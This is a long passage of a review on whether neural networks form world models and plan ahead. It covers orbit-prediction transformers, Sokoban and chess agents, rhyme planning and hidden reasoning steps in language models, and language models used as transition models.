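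*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear function recovered the coordinates from the tokens' vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Such poor representations of position make it hard to compute a distance, and harder still to compute a force that depends on its square.

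Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler data, with continuous coordinates instead of bins. They added noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions the networks could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force (about 0.999) better than the parameters of the ellipse.

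The reason is easy to see from the equation of motion. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration due to gravity, then for short steps

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2 .$$

A network that sees only the last two positions already has everything on the right-hand side except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, it has to compute the force in some form. The probe's success is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a linear formula can recover the acceleration from the input and an accurate prediction. Li and colleagues excluded a similar case, a vacuum that engineers train to announce its coordinates, from their definition of an emergent model.

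The experiment also recovered less than the full law. The strength of the star's pull was the same in every orbit, so the network never had to learn how force depends on the star's mass. Liu and colleagues did not extract a formula from the network. The short window made long-range predictions less accurate, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two.

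In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network's weights fixed and fitted only a linear probe to its activations. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training distribution, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. The fine-tuning data contained stars of a single mass, while the original training data had covered a wide range. Fine-tuning on this narrower data weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance, and the force depends on distance.

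When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's predictions, they got a formula that adds a $1/r^2$ term to a leftover expression in distance and mass. In Newton's law, the masses multiply the $1/r^2$ term. The probe's average error was also 24.5 per cent, so the network had an approximate representation of force rather than the law itself. Neither reply includes an edit to the network that would show whether it uses the force when it predicts an orbit.

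Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating what a network had learned before the test. In a simulation of a supernova, Internò and colleagues found that their networks predicted the explosion badly and that a linear probe could barely recover the explosion's energy, with a correlation of about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned to predict the energy during the fine-tuning itself.

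### What behaviour can settle

If a network with fixed weights gives different predictions after two routes, its activations must differ, so high distinction scores prove that it represents the corresponding states differently. Nayebi's theorem about memory rests on the same reasoning. A low compression score, however, does not prove that the network fails to represent two routes as ending at the same corner. The activations can encode the same position after both routes along with different information about each route, and either that information or a later error can change what the network accepts.

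A poor score can therefore come from a good map or a bad one. The taxi network trained on random walks had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read only 12.7 per cent of intersections to the same standard, so its poor score did reflect a poor map. Good predictions are just as ambiguous. Liu points out in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that people can catch a ball by extrapolating its curve without solving any equation of motion, and that several internal models can predict equally well when there is only one kind of task. For a single planet orbiting a star, extending an ellipse and calculating forces give the same answer. A chaotic system would distinguish the two methods, because its paths have no simple shape to extend.

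Behavioural tests show how reliable a network is under the tested conditions, and the taxi network's failures under heavy detours are real whatever its activations contain. But the failures alone don't show how to fix them. A network that had learned the wrong streets would need to learn new ones, whereas this one probably needs practice at long rides that are still far from their destination, the remedy Beckmann and colleagues suggest.

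## Look-ahead in game-playing networks

The taxi network encoded where a single move would lead, but it may never have compared several moves before choosing one. Game-playing programs usually compare moves using a search procedure, written by their engineers, that tries them out on a model of the game. Researchers have tested for look-ahead in two networks without such a procedure: an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, and the network inside a chess engine, with the engine's search switched off.

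A network's good play could come from look-ahead or from pattern recognition. One chess player sacrifices a knight after working out the checkmate that follows, and another does so because similar sacrifices worked in similar positions. The second player may also know which move usually comes next, so finding a future move represented in a network's activations does not show that the network looks ahead. It looks ahead only if its present move depends on a computation about what later moves would lead to.

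### A plan spread over the board

In Sokoban, the player has to move four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning and solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. Unlike agents such as MuZero, it has no built-in world model, only a recurrent network. The network's memory has the shape of the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network updates this memory three times before every move, and each update is called a tick.

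Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". For the box directions, a probe that read a square and its eight neighbours in the second layer scored about 0.93, where 1 means that it found every such square with no false alarms. A probe that read the same patch of the actual board scored about 0.4. For the agent's path, the scores were about 0.86 and 0.35. Probes that read only one square of the memory did nearly as well, so the network stores what will happen on a square at the matching place in its memory. The patch of board is a weaker control than an untrained network because it leaves out distant walls and boxes that affect the answer.

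The agent seems to store its plan as a map of arrows rather than as a list of its next ten actions, since probes with access to an entire layer predicted those actions only slightly better than probes on the raw board did.

### Watching and editing the plan

To see how plans form, Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels. This gave it 15 ticks to compute while the board stayed the same, and over those ticks the arrows became better predictions of what the agent went on to do. In individual levels, paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, a method called bidirectional search. Often several paths grew at once. Some early plans sent two boxes to the same target, and later ticks redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall during a level, the agent changed its plan to go round it, but when they removed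 a wall, it did not always switch to the shorter route. These examples come from levels built for the purpose, so they don't show how often the agent plans in this way.

A more systematic test used levels with a trap. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target brings an immediate reward but seals the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time steps. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three extra time steps to do the same. This result is consistent with a search that spreads along the corridor but doesn't establish one, because information in this network mostly travels between neighbouring squares, and any computation that connects the two ends would therefore take longer in a long corridor.

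Edits to the plan give stronger evidence. In 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path, which it normally took, or by a long one. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short path and an arrow to the first square of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random directions of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. These results show that the agent follows its arrows, but it could do so without evaluating them.

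A further edit, in another set of 200 trap levels, does test evaluation. Without extra time, the agent failed all of them. The researchers then added a single arrow at the mouth of the corridor, encoding that the agent would walk in there later. The arrow contained no information about the box, yet when they added it in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box aside and solved the level. The agent's current move therefore depended on whether it would interfere with a later one, as look-ahead requires.

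Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans the probes could read best also solved the most additional levels when given extra time. One would expect this if the agent used the time to improve its plans, but it is weaker evidence than the edits because two abilities can both improve during training without one depending on the other.

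### The plan in the weights

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and found a plan inside it that influenced its behaviour and predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. Training had encouraged the agent to sometimes walk in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how this agent builds its plan. They could read the plan without probes, directly from single channels, each of which holds one number per square. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move right. Of the agent's 96 channels, 59 represent paths. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier computation reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6 per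 cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

The rules for extending a path are in the network's kernels, small tables of weights that combine the values of neighbouring squares in the same way everywhere on the board. Suppose a box stands on the first of five squares in a row and the target is on the fifth. In idealised form, the plan develops as follows:

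1. The network recognises the box and the target, and activates "box right" on squares 1 and 4.
2. A forward kernel copies the activation from square 1 to square 2, and a backward kernel copies it from square 4 to square 3. The two halves of the path now meet.
3. The forward kernel would also extend the path beyond the target, but a negative signal from the target cancels this.

A wall on a path produces a negative value at its square. The kernels that extend a path also spread this value back along it, erasing the path so that another route can take over. Other kernels let a path turn corners. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. Removing the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

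These weights form part of a transition model, since they encode that a box pushed right moves one square right and that it cannot enter a wall. The agent evaluates plans more crudely. It usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's two halves meet sooner, but its activations don't represent a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer route.

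Each kernel is a local rule that a pattern recogniser might also contain. Look-ahead arises because the network repeatedly applies these rules to their own results. The rules also work on boards unlike those in training. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 grids, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, a result that memorised layouts could not explain.

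The study also shows that probes can be misleading. Attempts to change the agent's next action succeeded in 53.2 per cent of cases when made through the channels for its own movement, but in only 20.7 per cent when made through a probe's directions. The probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, like the probes that recovered a belief almost perfectly but barely changed the output when used to intervene.

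Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well, because the network's memory has the same layout as the game board and each move affects only nearby squares. Bush and colleagues found some signs of planning in another architecture and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

### Later moves in a chess network

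Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It chooses each move in one pass through its 15 layers and reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network is a transformer with one token position for each of the board's 64 squares. It receives the current board as input, so it does not have to reconstruct it from a list of moves as Karvonen's network did. In training, it learned to reproduce the results of searches that used an earlier network. Look-ahead would help with this task, but nothing in the network's design provides it.

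In one of the puzzles, white sacrifices a knight on g6, black has to take it with a pawn, and white's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should influence whether it plays the knight to g6.

They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the first move was no longer good, then copied one square's activations at one layer from the second run into the first. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The first move's target and the altered square also mattered, as expected. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each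 puzzle averaged only 0.55. This result is still compatible with pattern recognition. A rook that can reach h4 may be part of a familiar pattern, and damaging any important part of that pattern would make the network less likely to recognise it.

One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues cut only this connection, out of the head's 4,096 connections between squares. In more than a tenth of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 connections together. A pattern recogniser could also combine information from two squares, so the experiment shows where the information flows but not what kind of computation produced it.

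The second experiment is harder to explain that way. Some heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. The researchers chose the heads that matched the piece making the third move. They then blocked the information these heads carry from that move's target square to every other square except the one the piece would move from. In 60 per cent of puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The piece is not yet on the target square, so the network was apparently using what the piece could do from there. A pattern that includes the squares a piece could reach from its future position is close to look-ahead.

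Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to read the third move. Given the target square $t_1$ of the first move, the probe estimates the probability that the third move lands on square $y$ as

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right) ,$$

where $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations at the two squares, $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe finds the square the piece comes from. Their accuracy was 92 per cent after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of the network. The information is therefore there in a simple form, but a network that recognised the whole combination as a pattern could contain it too.

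### Which positions the claim covers

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500. They wanted positions where simple rules fail, so they dropped every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent in the position where it is played, and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent.

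These choices are reasonable for testing whether look-ahead ever occurs, but they do not show how common it is. The 92 per cent applies to forced lines that Leela solves correctly, and nobody would expect such accuracy in a quiet position with several reasonable continuations. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection. When the reply landed on a different square, the effects were generally weaker, and the single connection in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of that head.

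Another result fits poorly with step-by-step calculation. A player who calculates the knight sacrifice has to consider the pawn's capture, but patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even when that square differed from the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious, or that removing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move worse. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested.

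### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could predict the seventh move's target square better than chance, but with low accuracy. "Up to seven moves ahead" therefore describes the furthest look-ahead Cruz could detect, not a depth the network reaches reliably.

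The importance of the fifth move's square depended on which moves landed on the same square. It mattered a great deal if the opponent had just captured on the third move's square and the fifth move went elsewhere, but hardly at all if the fifth move recaptured on the square of the opponent's last move. The head in layer 12 followed the same rule at different points in a line, and it had more influence when the line ended in checkmate. This fits a search procedure, which would reuse the same mechanism at each step, but it also fits a collection of tactical patterns, which would depend on captures and checkmates. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

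Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the network evidently used information about both lines. But the probabilities have to add up to one, so lowering the probability of one of these moves tends to raise the other's, and two competing patterns would produce the same effect. The result is better evidence that the network represents several lines than that it works through them and compares the results.

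### Solutions that later layers override

Even where look-ahead works, it does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output step to the activations after each layer to see what the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move the highest probability, but the final output favored another move. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 solved ones. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles lead to checkmate.

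An intermediate layer might have favoured the right move by chance, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. They also cut the connection in layer 12 in puzzles where patching had shown signs of look-ahead and the winning move was still ahead in the second-to-last layer. The winning move lost its lead in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. In the rest, something else in the network must have supported the move, which could be look-ahead through other connections or simpler rules.

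The discarded moves have a common character. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. To measure this preference, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed scores for features such as the safety of the king from the chess program Stockfish. If $\Delta c_m$ is the change in such a score after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of that move after layer $\ell$, the layer's preference is

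$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\, \Delta c_m .$$

Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Shifting the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned caution overrides the solutions found by look-ahead. Their experiment supports a role for caution, but look-ahead probably supplied the recovered move less often than they conclude. A network that plays more aggressively will solve more puzzles whose answer is a sacrifice, whether or not it looks ahead. In a general collection of puzzles, the same edit also led the network to solve 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved before.

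The override does not come from the training target. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and the search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move. In 77.5 per cent of these puzzles, the second-to-last layer was closer to that target than the final output was. Such positions were probably too rare in training to correct a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games. The same training could therefore produce both the look-ahead and the heuristic that overrides it.

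## Evidence from large language models

Sokoban and chess have fixed rules, so researchers could check the networks' plans against the game. A language model trained on general text has no single game to track, so researchers test one small piece of the world at a time, such as the locations of cities, the rhyme at the end of a line or the contents of a simulated kitchen. Language models also improve quickly, so a failure in a model from 2023 may not occur in its successors.

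### Places, dates and plausible events

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of places, historical figures and artworks. Linear probes on the models' activations recovered the latitude and longitude of the places and the dates of the people and works. The predicted coordinates formed a recognisable map of the world.

One objection is that word counts already contain a rough map of this kind, so the map in the activations would have to improve on it to count as learned. The predicted map also shows only things that don't move. Paris has the same coordinates in every sentence, so a probe for them measures stored knowledge and doesn't test whether a model tracks a changing situation.

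Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, controlled for word statistics more carefully. Their main set of sentences described events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday), and all four kinds were about equally common in ordinary text. For any two categories, the researchers took $N$ matching pairs of sentences, subtracted one sentence's activations at the full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences:

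$$\bar v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right) .$$

To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along $\bar v$.

In models with at least two billion parameters, this method worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, and sometimes far better. It also worked on pairs that simple word association can't tell apart, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". For example, 5 per cent of people called it possible to clean a cloud. The prediction using these directions in Gemma-2-9B was 9 per cent, while the prediction from sentence probabilities was 57 per cent.

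In models with fewer than two billion parameters, the directions were less reliable, and sentence probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. Size may not be the only reason, because four of the six smaller models were versions of GPT-2 from 2019, which had much less training text than the others. Comparing copies of a single model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in training avoids this problem. The model first separated inconceivable events from the rest, and only later separated improbable events from impossible ones.

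Models from 2024 thus encode something about what can happen in the world. But the only evidence that they use this information is a preliminary test in which Lepori and colleagues steered a model's text along these directions. A model's judgement about a single sentence is also weak evidence of whether it can follow a sequence of events.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Someone writing a rhyming couplet can improvise the second line and look for a rhyme at the end, or pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it. Only the second method requires looking ahead. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

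The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of each layer's computation using features that are usually inactive and often easy to interpret. They then traced which features had contributed to the model writing "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the model writing "like", through features for comparisons.

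Edits to the model confirmed this. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the next line ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In a poem about boxes of books, for example, the model described the shelves as "vibrant and green". In the carrot couplet, the same kind of edit worked only at the line break.

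The model's choice of "like" therefore depended on a word it had not yet written, which is a simple form of look-ahead. The tracing doesn't show that the model worked out a line for each candidate and compared the lines. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the second network lacked the right features.

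How common such planning is depends partly on the definition. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires that a model's representation of a later word both cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and shape the words leading up to it (backward planning). The study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

In the simplest test, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is about to write "accountant". Only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for the coming noun were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had such features, and amplifying them fivefold greatly improved their answers.

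Couplets were harder, with the largest model rhyming about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the model ended the second line on the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the words of the original line did. The model used attention to retrieve the rhyme from the first line only near the end of the second, which is closer to improvising than to planning.

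By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What's the plan?* that implicit planning is universal in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models in this range, including Qwen-3 models. They averaged a model's activations over first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages at a single position. This changed both the second line's rhyme and the words before it. In a further test, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model complete what remained. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance.

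The two sets of results are compatible, because a weak tendency to write towards a rhyme could beat chance without making the new line better suited to its rhyme than the old one. Maar and colleagues' edits worked consistently at the last word of the first line, but editing there is much like changing that word in the prompt. Their success shows that the second line depends on the word it has to rhyme with, but not whether the model has already picked a rhyme.

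In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separately tested the last word of a couplet's first line and the line break after it, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, although this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, but they did when the activations at the rhyme word were replaced instead. These two models therefore don't rely on a plan stored at the line break, even though the probe could predict the rhyme from there. They may still take the rhyme into account as they write by attending to the first line at every step.

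### Intermediate steps that do not appear in the output

A model may compute things that it never writes. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues found that features representing Texas were active as it computed the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model combined this two-step inference, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, with a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

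*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, reports similar tests on newer models. The method measures how a small change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and all later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] .$$

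Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means such an activation usually makes the model more likely to write that token, now or later.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" scored high in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, these swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

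The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the exchange would have changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared exchanges of the intermediate concept with exchanges of the answer. Exchanges of the concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, so the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. The steps of longer calculations also appeared in order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the list in turn, followed by 49.

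Most of these steps are not look-ahead, because "spider" and "21" don't represent anything that will happen later. The paper does include a rhyme, though. After "The soldier marched into the night", the word "fight" scored high at the start of the next line, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, as the edits to Claude 3.5 Haiku had a year earlier.

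### Predicting the result of an action

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as transition models in five text-only environments. An agent types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the language model predicts the environment's reply and whether the task is now complete. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the true reply exactly.

The researchers prompted seven commercial models, with and without three worked examples. They also fine-tuned two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best prompted model in nearly every test, and for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

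| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Exact matching understates how well the prompted models predict, because it marks a correct prediction as wrong if the wording differs. GPT-5 scored 13.1 per cent in SciWorld without examples, far below the older GPT-4o's 45.8 per cent, but three examples raised GPT-5's score to 49.4 per cent. The examples probably taught it the format, since three are unlikely to have taught it much science. The scores are therefore a lower limit on what these models encoded about the effects of actions.

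The fine-tuned models' scores show what such networks can learn when trained to predict results, not what they pick up from general text. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria, an internal model learned this way would not be emergent. Zhu likewise treats such training as a supplement to whatever ordinary text provides. However, agents in ALFWorld succeeded about as often in the simulated environment as in the real one, even with new layouts and new types of room, so the fine-tuned models did not just memorise rooms.

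Small errors can add up over many steps. To measure this, Li and colleagues had agents complete whole tasks inside the fine-tuned model's simulation and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when acting in the real environment from the start. For the fine-tuned Qwen model, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop.

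The shop was difficult because the model had to invent search results, and nothing in the conversation determined what the shop had in stock. When the simulation started from real search results, the ratio for the agent GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1. So the model predicted the consequences of actions much better than it guessed missing facts. Unfamiliar agent behaviour also caused errors. A model that had learned SciWorld only from GPT-4o's actions had a ratio of 0.49 with the weaker agent GPT-4o-mini, which makes different mistakes. Training on the same number of interactions from four agents raised the ratio to 0.81.

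A transition model can also support look-ahead if a surrounding program uses it to predict an action's outcome before the agent acts. In WebShop, a purchase can't be undone, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to ten such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 34.9 per cent. The researchers supplied the procedure, so this is not evidence that a language model looks ahead by itself.

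### Pulleys, mazes and unused representations

In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) borrowed a test from research on how people reason about machines. They gave language models the source code for diagrams of pulley systems and asked for the mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The true values ranged from 1 to 5, so a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4 were right 23 to 26 per cent of the time.

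The models' estimates of mechanical advantage mostly followed the number of pulleys and largely ignored irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. Counting pulleys is a reasonable heuristic, because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage. In a second test, the models had to choose between a working system and one with the same parts in random places, and they were right 81 per cent of the time on average. In a third, the parts of the useless system were connected but transferred no force to the weight, and GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were right only 51 per cent of the time. They could apparently recognise randomly placed parts, but could not work out how force passes through the ropes.

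The models were given only code, so they had to work out where everything was from lists of coordinates before they could reason about forces. The test doesn't show which of these two steps failed. The newest of the four models dates from November 2024, so the results don't show how current models would do.

How well a language model solves mazes can depend heavily on the input format. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes tests of four models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. Gemini solved 80 to 86 per cent of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 16 to 34 per cent when it showed the maze as a grid. The paper concludes that these models lack a robust spatial world model.

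That conclusion is too strong to draw from the maze scores alone. The list states the connections directly, but a model given the grid must first work them out from rows of symbols. A model could do this badly and still solve any maze it had read correctly. The taxi network also produced illegal routes despite having an accurate map. But the paper reports a second problem that is harder to attribute to the format. When the models answered a series of questions about distances in the same maze, they treated each question separately instead of building on earlier answers.

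A model may also form a good representation and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models new meanings defined only in the prompt. Open models encoded these meanings in their activations but had trouble using them to predict the next token or to perform a task that required adapting to a new world. The best commercial reasoning models also failed to apply the new patterns reliably, though researchers can't inspect their activations to check whether they had encoded them. Similarly, a probe could read the belief state in OLMo-2-1B, but that state did not control the model's predictions.

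A model may use a representation for some tasks and not others. In the Anthropic workspace paper, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Testing only the continuation would have suggested that the model did not use this representation at all.

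### The sceptical reading and the replies

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) requires a world model to be causal, abstract and easy to use, not just a large set of statistical associations. Mitchell finds the linear probes and edits in Othello-GPT impressive, but later work suggested that the network computes the board from many local rules, some of which contradict each other. Large language models can store far more rules, whereas people, with their limited memory and energy, may have to form abstract models instead. Mitchell concludes that there is not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

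Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. Hanna and Ameisen call the planning abilities of the Qwen-3 models "piecemeal", since a model that plans ahead to write "an" before "accountant" may not plan ahead when it writes a couplet.

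Heuristics can be more general than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the year of a journal article from the volume number. Suppressing the feature changed the predicted year.

The workspace paper reports a more direct test. If a model had a separate rule for every kind of question about France, each rule could encode the country differently, and a single edit would not affect them all. The researchers swapped the directions for "France" and "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly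 for numbers. Models therefore use some of the same representations for different tasks, though the method may miss others that don't correspond to a single token.

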